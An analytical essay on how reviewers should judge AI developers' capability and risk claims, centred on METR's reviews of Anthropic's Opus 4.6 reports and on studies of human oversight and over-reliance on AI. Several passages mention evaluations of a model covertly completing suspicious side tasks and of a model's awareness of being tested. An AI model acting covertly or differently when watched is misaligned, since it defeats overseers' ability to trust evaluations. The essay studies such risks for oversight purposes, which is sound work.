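Anthropic had tests meant to show that a model couldn't do the work of an entry-level researcher, but such tests can show this clearly only while models score badly on them. Opus 4.6 was at or near the top score on most tasks in one internal set, which involved improving machine-learning code and training small models. On another set, partly built from scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects, it scored 0.613. The designer of that set had judged that Anthropic could rule out the abilities of an entry-level researcher only if the score was below 0.6. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an essay critical of the model's system card, adds that an experimental set-up achieved a 427-fold speed-up on a task with a 100-fold threshold.

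These results didn't prove that the model could do the job. Anthropic thought the model might be approaching the level of junior staff on well-defined tasks with clear criteria for success, the kind easiest to turn into tests. To judge the rest of the job, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. thezvi thought releasing Opus 4.6 was correct but was alarmed that Anthropic had fallen back on the survey.

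### Sixteen answers

In the survey, sixteen people judged whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. Eleven chose the most sceptical answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three said that replacement was likely, and two said that it was already possible.

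Anthropic followed up with those five in direct messages. It concluded that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering something different. That may well be true, but the person still didn't say no. METR's more accurate version is that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one didn't answer.

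One missing answer out of 16 hardly changes the result, but the error was hard for anyone outside Anthropic to find. In March, METR itself wrote in a review of another Anthropic report that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned that this was wrong only when Anthropic sent it more detail.

Anthropic's choice of whom to contact is a bigger problem. Some of the eleven may also have misread the question, but nobody asked them, so the follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction. METR also thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to believe Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

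The form may also have influenced people's answers. Staff could see from its title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher level in the company's safety policy. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these issues minor, along with the small number of respondents. It was more concerned about whether staff can judge such things at all. Its experience running randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity made it doubt that people's estimates are well calibrated, especially when they estimate the most that anyone could get out of a model they have barely used.

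### What "under 50%" can show

Suppose one researcher privately thinks there is a 1% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague within three months, and another thinks there is a 40% chance. If both answer honestly, both tick the same box. The probability of the tick is 1 in either case, so the likelihood ratio between the two opinions is

1 / 1 = 1

and the tick gives a reviewer no help in telling them apart. It does tell her that neither researcher thinks replacement is more likely than not. But an overseer whose break-even probability is 5% would apply safeguards at 40% and leave them off at 1%, so this is the difference she needs to know about. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

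Sixteen ticks could still be informative as a group, because opinions vary. Suppose about 30% of staff would put the chance above 50% if the typical estimate were 40%, but almost nobody would if the typical estimate were 1%. The probability that sixteen independent answers would all be "unlikely" is then 0.7¹⁶, or about 1 in 300, in the first case and nearly 1 in the second. A unanimous survey would therefore be strong evidence that staff thought the chance was small.

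The survey became unanimous, or nearly so, only after Anthropic had spoken to the five people who at first answered differently. On the same invented figures, if the typical estimate were 40%, we would expect about five people to answer above 50%. If it were 1%, five such answers would be extremely unlikely unless those people had misunderstood the question. So the survey is reassuring only if Anthropic's explanation of the five answers is right, and readers of its report can't check that.

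### From the survey to "very low"

Even a perfect survey would have supported only the start of Anthropic's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Opus 4.6 can't easily be made to replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. So it can't fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so the model can't fully automate those either.
4. So the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field is very low.

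The inference that a model that can't do a junior researcher's job can't do the work of the whole staff is strong. METR thought the claim about other fields was probably correct, but that Anthropic should have argued for it, for example by comparing models with human experts in several fields. METR didn't investigate the claim deeply because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons.

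It disagreed more with the last step. AI might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still choose what to study. Research could then go much faster without being fully automated, and very fast progress is one of the dangers Anthropic describes. The survey contained a hint of this, as staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. We shouldn't put much weight on that figure if METR is right about calibration, and doubling one person's output needn't double the pace of a whole field. But a risk assessment that considers only full automation would leave out such evidence altogether.

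METR kept three judgements separate. Adequacy of information is about whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly, or has left ambiguities that it could easily resolve by sharing more. Analytical rigour is about whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is realistic about how strong it is. Agreement is about whether METR believes the claim, given all the evidence it knows of, from any source. Its ratings of three of the main claims were:

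| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |

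METR therefore accepted both the claim about the model's abilities and the claim about risk, but wasn't sure that the first was enough to support the second. A reader who asked only whether METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this doubt.

The "sufficient" ratings for information come from the second version of the review, in which METR assumes that Anthropic will correct its report. In the first version, METR counted the misreported survey answer as a significant issue. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first version because it is based on the report as Anthropic wrote it.

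METR's rating of the rigour of Anthropic's reasoning depends partly on facts that Anthropic didn't use. METR calls a flaw "significant" if it adds real uncertainty but doesn't affect the key conclusion, and "critical" if it makes METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. METR gave no critical ratings, but it says that without outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and probably would have called some flaws critical if Anthropic couldn't supply enough. The same argument would therefore have deserved a harsher rating in February, when less was known about the model.

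### The evidence that persuaded METR

METR had two main sources of evidence outside the report. One was its own testing, including its measurement of the model's time horizon and early results on a newer benchmark called MirrorCode. The other was public use of Opus 4.6. By the time of the review, people had been using the model for months, and there were no credible reports that it had automated much of any field of research relevant to these risks.

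The time-horizon estimate was very uncertain, so the conclusion probably rested largely on the months of public use. Suppose a reviewer initially thought it 10% likely that the model could automate research in some dangerous field. If it could, there might be a 10% chance that months would pass without a credible report of it. If it couldn't, there would almost certainly be no such report. The absence of reports then has a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 10, which lowers her estimate from 10% to about 1%. A company that had automated its research might keep quiet about it, but for no report to appear, everyone else who had done the same with a publicly available model would have to keep quiet too.

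Anthropic also gave METR unpublished material, including an analysis of how Anthropic's staff used the model, results from an index of general capability and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this material meaningful but still needed the outside evidence to conclude that the risk was very low. If METR had relied on the published report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

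Most of the outside evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. It can justify believing in May that the risk had been very low, but it can't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for saying so in February.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) is a milder case. METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 taking harmful actions of its own that contributed to a catastrophe. But it thought the model's awareness of being tested weakened some of the evidence, and that a survey of 16 employees wouldn't reliably catch dangerous new abilities. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability.

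Experience after release strengthened the March conclusion, but METR might have accepted it anyway, whereas the May conclusion depended on outside evidence. The likely reason for the difference is that the sabotage report had several other kinds of evidence behind it, such as tests of the model's behaviour and monitoring of its use inside the company, while the argument about automated research relied mainly on the survey.

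Private information also changed METR's opinion in March, and not always in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic had reported a high score on a test of whether the model could complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to act covertly, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

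### Anthropic's side, and what changed

Anthropic disclosed many of these weaknesses. It wrote that ruling out the abilities of an entry-level researcher was harder for this model than for earlier ones, and that it had low confidence in its estimate of how steadily its models were improving. It also said that some of the staff's experience was with earlier versions of Opus 4.6. It surveyed people in general research and infrastructure roles because earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users.

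The most useful part of the survey may be what staff wrote about the model's failings. They said it couldn't manage itself through week-long, ambiguous tasks, didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities, and struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new. These descriptions are more useful to a reviewer than a count of ticks because someone can test the next model for the same failings, for example by giving it a week-long, ambiguous task.

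METR expected Anthropic to correct the report by saying that one respondent had never answered directly and by adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements that staff were asked to imagine. The survey had used that word, and leaving it out of the report made the finding sound slightly stronger than it was, because staff who doubt that modest improvements would be enough may still think that large ones would be.

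Neither correction addresses METR's main objections, but Anthropic's later evidence addresses several of them, though METR's review may or may not have prompted it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes the August edition, which introduced a test called CoBench. The test measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic has already solved internally, excluding those that Claude Mythos Preview handles reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

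A reader can see how far 62.8% is from 85%, but a tick in the "unlikely" box shows no such distance. Anthropic still has to justify the 85% figure. Also, finding the cause of an old problem is only part of research. Another part is choosing which problem to work on, which CoBench doesn't appear to test.

By August, Anthropic was also directly estimating how much AI had sped up AI progress. Its threshold was a doubling of the pace because of automation, and it estimated that the speedup was smaller than that. Estimating the speedup directly answers the objection that research needn't be fully automated to be dangerous. Anthropic had also looked at other fields, including robotics, biotechnology and energy, though its estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from an interview with one person.

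Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was now seeing signs of acceleration in its models' ability to do automated research. In its September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low, up from very low for Opus 4.6 in the February report. The card makes a much broader case than 16 opinions. It covers CoBench, measures of acceleration, the trend in general capability and the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, and Anthropic adds that METR's own tests gave consistent findings.

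In another February rating, the conclusion needed correcting as well as the evidence. Anthropic had called the risk that its models would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon very low but not negligible, partly because filters blocked dangerous requests to its more capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later raised the rating to low. The February report did not mention the missing filters, so a reader could have followed every step of its argument and found it persuasive.

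### Agreeing from public evidence

A conclusion can be right even when the published evidence does not support it, and this is the main weakness of any review that relies on that evidence alone. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, its threshold for helping to make novel weapons. A group of outside reviewers examined the published evidence and agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold. But they noted that the judgement depended heavily on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed help with chemical weapons.

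The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too few resources on a test of designing RNA sequences. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, worth about $50 at the public price, while human participants had two to three hours of skilled work. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They couldn't tell how much this mattered without seeing how the model's score changed with a larger budget, and they asked Anthropic to publish that or let an outside assessor examine the unpublished data.

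Their agreement adds little to Anthropic's own verdict. Suppose careful readers would find the system card persuasive 90% of the time if the model really is below the threshold. If it is above the threshold and Anthropic's experts missed this, the card would look much the same, and readers might still find it persuasive 80% of the time. Their agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. A second group would add even less, because they would read the same card. The review was still worth doing, because it identified the points the conclusion depends on and the data that would settle them.

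METR could contribute more because it had run its own tests and could ask Anthropic questions, although Anthropic could veto publication. Its May review is especially useful because METR states what it would have concluded from Anthropic's published evidence alone. Any reviewer can do the same. If they would have disagreed, the developer hasn't given them a reason to agree, however confident they are in the conclusion. An overseer who relies on their agreement is then relying on their other evidence, and needs to know what it is and whether it will be available next time.

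METR's conclusion covers Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models, and explicitly excludes the more capable Mythos Preview. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so outsiders won't be able to learn what it can do from months of public use. thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so. For a model like this, outsiders will have only what Anthropic publishes, unless the company lets them test the model or examine its records.

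## What must a reviewer know and be able to do?

A reviewer can misread a good report, or understand it but have no way to act on it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively. They focus on people who supervise a system in use, and treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight.

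A reviewer needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. She also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough to see a risk and what would reduce it. She needs the self-control to choose an action and carry it out. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, because someone who doesn't want to reduce the risk won't do so reliably. On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

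The conditions carry over to reviewing an evaluation, but a review can fail in different ways.

| Condition | Overseeing a factory robot | Reviewing an evaluation | How a review can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A stop button that works | Authority to demand evidence, or to delay or refuse a release | Executives read the review after the launch |
| Epistemic access | Knowing what the robot is doing and what could go wrong | Knowing how the test worked and what its result supports | The report omits the number of attempts |
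| Self-control | Staying alert through a dull shift | Having the time and attention to think | 300 pages arrive two days before the decision |
| Fitting intentions | Wanting to prevent injuries | Wanting the right verdict, whatever it is | The reviewer's bonus depends on the launch |

Sterz and colleagues call a choice that only seems to make a difference a "pseudo-option". Reviewers have only a pseudo-option if executives read their review after the launch. Sterz and colleagues also warn that accountability can backfire, because an overseer who has to file a report each time she overrides a system may stop overriding it. A company gives its reviewers the same incentive if it demands written reasons for objections but not for approvals. It could remove that incentive by demanding reasons for both.

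Experience alone may not make a reviewer better at the job. A reviewer who wrongly accepts a claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability may not find out for months, if ever, whereas a robot's overseer often finds out quickly whether she was right.

### Article 14 and a newer framework

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers the oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine, while they are in use. A company that supplies such a system must enable the system's overseers to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override it, and stop it.

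Sterz and colleagues match most of this list to their conditions. Understanding the system and interpreting its output are forms of epistemic access, while overriding and stopping it require causal power and self-control. Their condition of fitting intentions has almost no counterpart in the list because the law is about what people do, although large fines give companies a motive to comply. Sterz and colleagues also find the list uneven, because it specifies a stop button but leaves "properly understand" open to interpretation. The list mentions a system's output but not its input, which would be a serious gap in a review of test results, since a score means little to a reviewer who doesn't know what the testers asked.

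The overseers described in Article 14 have to learn a system's limits, and evaluation results are an obvious source. They therefore need many of the same skills as a person who reviews a general-purpose model before release, although the article doesn't directly help that reviewer.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer framework that divides the conditions more finely into whether the relevant information is available to overseers, whether they notice it, and whether they interpret it correctly. Suppose test answers leaked into a model's training data and a reviewer doesn't take this into account. The developer may not have disclosed the leak, or she may have overlooked it in a long report, or she may have read about it and not seen why it mattered. Better disclosure would fix only the first problem. The other two call for a clearer report or a better-trained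 reviewer.

For interventions, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the overseer can act and whether the action is feasible given its cost and the time available. They count willingness as part of being able to act, whereas Sterz and colleagues make intentions a separate condition. Treating intentions separately seems more useful for reviewers, because a conflict of interest can affect how a reviewer reads the evidence as well as what she does about it.

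### Working through a claim

Suppose a system card reports that a model failed in all 40 attempts to write a working attack on known software flaws, and concludes that the model gives attackers no meaningful help. A good reviewer starts by restating the result with its conditions: this version of the model, working alone with a command line, made four attempts at each of ten flaws and never produced a working attack.

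Restated like this, the result is about a model working alone, while the conclusion is about people who use it. The developer has assumed that a model that can't finish an attack can't help someone who can do the remaining steps. Nobody tested that assumption, and it may well be false, since a model that completes most of the steps could save a skilled attacker days of work.

The reviewer then works out how much the 40 failures show about the model alone. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 7%. If success depends almost entirely on the flaw, she has only ten observations, and the bound rises to 26%.

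She also asks for ten transcripts and picks them at random herself, because a developer might choose the tidiest. If a broken tool had spoiled 12 of the 40 runs, her ten transcripts would include at least one spoiled run 98% of the time. In each transcript she looks for where the model failed and tries to tell whether it lacked the skill, refused the task or ran out of time.

Next she asks what the developer would have written in the card if the claim had been false. If the model had succeeded three times, the developer might have written that those flaws were old and well documented, and still concluded that the model gave no meaningful help. If so, the conclusion is very weak evidence, and she should rely only on the count and the transcripts. A developer can avoid this doubt by stating before the test what result would change its conclusion.

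Finally, she might write that the card gives fair evidence that the model rarely completes such attacks alone in this set-up, but that it doesn't establish the claim about help to attackers. That claim could still be true, so the overseer has to base the decision on other evidence or on the consequences of being wrong.

A reviewer needs to know some statistics and work very carefully to do this, but she needs little knowledge of hacking. Judging whether the ten flaws were unusually hard requires a specialist, and the reviewer should know to consult one.

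### Getting an answer

A reviewer who asks for "more detail" may only get more pages. The reviewer in the example could instead ask for ten specific transcripts by Friday, explain that they could change her verdict, and say that without them she will treat the claim as not shown. The deadline prevents the developer from delaying until the release, when the answer would no longer matter, and prevents the reviewer from holding up the release indefinitely.

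If the reviewer doesn't get the transcripts, she has to refuse approval or take the matter to someone who can. Gaube and colleagues recommend settling decision thresholds and escalation procedures in advance and recording who has authority to halt a system. When they applied their template to a hiring system, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. A release committee with ten members could easily have the same problem. A reviewer with no authority to stop anything can still record her objection, but she lacks causal power in that decision unless someone with authority has to answer the objection.

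### How people judge what a model can do

People often form a view of an AI system from a few of its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of this. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic.

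For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's beliefs about the other. When people did change their beliefs, they followed patterns that software could learn. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, the best program correctly identified the pair that had about 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would change their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

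Vafa and colleagues used this program to estimate how well people's expectations would fit eight real models. Let y be 1 if a model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the probability that a person gives to a correct answer. The person's expectation then earns

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where α is the weight on doubting wrong answers. Someone who would use a model only when at least 99% sure of its answer has an α of 99. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, at 0.569 out of 1. At an α of 99 it had the worst, at 0.379. People would have trusted it on too many questions that it got wrong.

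All eight models scored about the same at that weight, between 0.379 and 0.392. With α so high, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about wrong answers, so these low scores mean that people would have given those answers roughly a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced them. Llama 2, one of the eight, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic, which few people would expect of a human economist.

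The ranking of these older models doesn't apply to current ones, and people may have learned more since 2024 about where AI fails. Participants also saw only one answer at a time, from an unnamed model, while a reviewer usually has far more information. But a few impressive transcripts in a system card can lead a reviewer to make the same kind of guess about everything else the model can do.

Professionals seem more cautious, at least about benchmarks. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against them. All of them used scores to compare models, but few treated a score as a measure of a model's absolute capability. One compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people. A policy researcher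 said that informing policy requires knowing a model's absolute capabilities. Only three of the 19 worked in policy, so the study provides little evidence about the people who most resemble reviewers.

The interviewees also gave bad scores more weight than good ones. A low score could stop a product, but a high score didn't guarantee its release. This makes sense for a company that wants its product to work. A reviewer who is worried about a dangerous ability should avoid doing the same, because a low score would reassure her and could be the result of poor elicitation.

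People who distrust scores don't necessarily have a better source of information. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, which rank models by their scores or by users' votes. The researchers distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. Seven of the eight chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. The sample was very small and recruited through one university and its contacts, but the interviews suggest that technical people aren't necessarily practised at reading evaluations.

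### Relying on advice too much or too little

A reviewer usually reads the developer's conclusion before reaching her own, and it may anchor her judgement. This effect can be measured as it is in experiments on advice. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers commonly record a person's answer, show her some advice and record her final answer. They then count how often people switch to the advice, or measure how far they move towards it. If a reviewer thinks a claim is 20% likely, reads a report that puts it at 60% and ends up at 50%, she has moved three-quarters of the way. That is too far if the report is bad but may not be far enough if it is good, so researchers have to measure reliance on good and bad advice separately.

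*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

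Physicians gave up correct answers much more often when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, she kept her answer in 23 of 25 cases if she thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if she thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians decided for themselves which sources were supportive, so the questions in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, many physicians gave up correct answers even though they had committed to an answer beforehand and examined the sources, two precautions that people often recommend.

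Feedback and confidence both seem to help people resist an unhelpful assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which a consistently unhelpful assistant still persuaded people 61% of the time if they had been unsure of their own answer. The rate fell to 21%, not significantly above chance, only when people had been very confident and had also received feedback showing that the assistant was unhelpful. In the final trials without feedback, assistants changed people's minds 89% of the time when they had been unsure and 44% of the time when they had been confident.

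A reviewer's reading habits matter too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people working with a language model that researchers had supplied with plausible falsehoods. Participants who relied least on the model made sure they understood the task and worked through the material in small steps. Those who relied most on it often skipped that stage, copied whole paragraphs, and accepted false statements even after hesitating over them.

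These participants were not reviewing capability claims, but a reviewer often resembles the unsure ones, because she has no independent measurement of the model and rarely learns whether she was right.

### Measuring a reviewer's judgement

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring AI as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, gives separate measures of how well a person can tell two things apart and how readily she raises an alarm. An organisation could apply it to reviewers by giving them a mixture of adequate and inadequate reports and recording which ones they flag.

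Let H be the share of inadequate reports that a reviewer flags, and F the share of adequate ones. Her sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that she does no better than chance. Her caution about raising an alarm is

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

and a higher c means that she needs more persuading before she flags a report. Here are two invented reviewers:

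| Reviewer | Flags inadequate reports | Flags adequate reports | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Ben | 50% | 8% | 1.41 | 0.70 |

Ana and Ben are about equally good at telling the reports apart. Ana simply flags more of them.

Ben would look better than Ana on overall accuracy. Suppose 20 of every 100 reports are inadequate. Ana judges 72 correctly and Ben about 84, but someone who approved every report without reading it would get 80 right. Ana misses 4 inadequate reports and flags 24 adequate ones, while Ben misses 10 and flags about 6. Ana's errors therefore do less harm in total if missing an inadequate report is more than about three times as harmful as flagging an adequate one, which is likely if the reports concern catastrophic risks.

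An overseer who prefers Ana's balance may only have to tell Ben to flag reports on weaker suspicion. A low d′ is harder to fix, because either the reviewer needs more training or the reports lack the information she needs.

The same calculation clarifies how the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study responded to the AI's answers. A hit is a case where a physician who was wrong adopted the AI's correct answer, and a false alarm is one where a physician who was right switched to the AI's incorrect answer. When the AI's answer had no apparent support from a source, the hit rate was 34% and the false alarm rate was 8%, which gives a d′ of about 1.0. When it had apparent support, the rates were 77% and 65%, which gives a d′ of about 0.3. With so few cases, the fall in d′ could be due to chance. But the physicians also became much less cautious, accepting the AI's answer far more readily whether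 or not it was right, and that change is much too large to be due to chance.

### Tests with known faults, and checklists

To measure H and F, someone has to know which reports are inadequate. One way is to take sound reports and add flaws to some of them, for instance by removing the number of attempts or extending a conclusion beyond the tasks tested. The inadequate reports should include some with true conclusions, since METR's reviews show that a reviewer can accept a claim and still find the reasoning for it poor.

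Some faults, such as Anthropic's error about its staff survey, cannot be found from the text alone. A fair test of reviewers would exclude such faults or give credit to a reviewer who asks for the record that would reveal them.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of d′. If Ana flags 8 of 10 inadequate reports and 3 of 10 adequate ones, her true d′ could be from about 0.2 to 2.6. With 100 of each, at the same rates, the range would be about 1.0 to 1.7, but 200 system cards are too many for one reviewer to read for a test. An organisation could instead test reviewers on single claims with a page of evidence each, or pool the results of a whole team. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones, so a reviewer with a high d′ in the test may have a lower d′ at work.

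Such tests can also give reviewers feedback that ordinary reviewing lacks, by showing them afterwards which faults they missed. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter a system's errors during their training can get better at recognising them later.

A checklist takes much less work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a hypothetical one based on Article 14, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. An auditor could tick every item for an overseer who never notices a fault. More detailed items, such as the overseer's skills or the length of her shifts, would help, but there is no obvious point at which to stop adding them.

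Langer and colleagues' alternative is to observe whether overseers actually catch errors and intervene. This requires expertise in running studies with human participants, and the results may not transfer from one setting to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests. Some requirements also have no agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, using empirical tests where a checklist gives no clear result. Testing suits reviewers of capability claims because testers can plant faults and so know what the reviewers should find.

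### When there is too much to read

All this assumes that a person can take in the evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who supervise AI agents often can't. An agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than its user can follow, and a user who has to approve one action after another stops paying attention. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues add that long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight depends on.

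A reviewer of test results has an easier job than a live supervisor because no agent is waiting for her approval, but she may still have more transcripts than she can read. At 20 minutes each, 2,000 transcripts would take one person about four months of full-time work. A random sample will reveal a fault that affects many runs, but will probably miss one that affects only two or three.

A team can read more than one reviewer can, and it can also judge better if its members work independently. If two reviewers like Ben read the same report, make independent mistakes, and flag it when either objects, they would flag 75% of inadequate reports and 15% of adequate ones. This raises d′ from 1.41 to about 1.70. If they always make the same mistakes, the second reviewer adds nothing, so they should write down their verdicts before they talk. For certain identification systems, Article 14 similarly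 requires that at least two competent people usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Team members can also specialise. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes experts in the subject from people trained to detect AI failures. In a review of biological tests, a biologist could judge whether the tasks resemble real laboratory work, while someone else checks the statistics and looks for leaked answers. One person still has to make sure their findings fit together and take responsibility for the verdict, which means trusting specialists whose work she can't fully check.

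The remaining option is to let an AI system do the first reading. Suppose that 10 of the 2,000 transcripts show cheating, and an assistant flags 9 of these along with 2% of the rest. The reviewer then reads about 49 transcripts, which takes two days instead of four months. But she now sees mostly what the assistant chose. If the assistant comes from the same developer as the tested model, it may also share that model's blind spots.

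She can guard against the assistant's larger oversights by reading a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. A sample of 100 would have only about a 5% chance of including the single case it missed. But if the assistant had overlooked a whole type of cheating, present in 100 of the unflagged transcripts, the sample would almost certainly include an example.

The slower danger is that she loses the skill to notice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operators get less practice and are less prepared when it fails. Gaube and colleagues cite recent evidence of such deskilling, including an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. We don't know whether people who review evaluations also lose skill this way, but the mechanism would be the same.

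Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers build in pauses for thought, and that employers rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and protect their expertise. For reviewers, that could mean handling one report in ten without the assistant, with faults planted in some of the assisted reports and some of the unassisted ones. If a team's unassisted d′ fell from 1.4 to 0.8 over a year while its assisted score stayed high, its manager would know that the reviewers were becoming less able to catch the assistant's mistakes.

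## What can an outside audit add?

Even a skilled reviewer usually can't rerun the tests behind a system card. She has no access to an unreleased model and perhaps no laboratory, so she relies on other people's reports. An audit, a structured examination by people who did not build the system, gives her a second account. That helps only if the auditors could have found something the developer missed or left out, and were free to publish it.

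### Believing on someone else's evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) asks how we can rationally believe things for which only other people have the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He answers that we have good reason to believe a claim if we have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it, even if we can't repeat that person's inquiry, judge its merits or understand it. If such beliefs were irrational, he argues, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because nobody can check more than a little of what is known.

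A regulator who accepts an outside laboratory's finding that a model gives poor advice on growing viruses is in B's position. She has evidence about the laboratory, such as who worked on the test and how long they had the model. Hardwig denies that this evidence supports the finding itself, because learning that A has made the case for a claim does not strengthen that case. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this "no-evidence thesis" but agrees that experts' dependence on one another matters.

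Almassi's position is more useful to an overseer. If a laboratory is more likely to report a finding when it is true than when it is false, the report has a likelihood ratio above 1 and should raise her probability that the finding is true, even if she can't follow the method. But Hardwig is right that her reasons for believing the finding depend on the laboratory's. If the laboratory's equipment was faulty, she no longer has good reason to believe the finding either, and she may never find out.

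Someone who relies on an expert could ask a second expert about the first. Hardwig replies that this only extends her reliance, since she now believes that the second expert has good reasons to believe that the first has good reasons. An audit often creates a chain like this. The overseer trusts the auditor, who trusts the developer's records, which engineers compiled. Hardwig insists that a sound chain must end with someone who has the evidence, so a reviewer should ask where the chain ends. An auditor who read 200 transcripts is much closer to the evidence than one who read the developer's summary of them.

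### Choosing between experts

Suppose a developer says its model is below a capability threshold and an outside evaluator says it is above. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers how a novice can choose between two rival experts without becoming an expert herself. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

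The arguments are the hardest of these to use. Many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning a novice can't tell whether they are true. A regulator may not know, for example, whether a written virology test resembles work at a bench. She can still notice that one side answers every objection and the other never does. Goldman treats this as an indirect sign of greater expertise, but warns that quick, smooth replies are a much poorer sign because people can be coached to give them. An overseer could reduce that problem by asking the developer and the evaluator to answer each other's points in writing.

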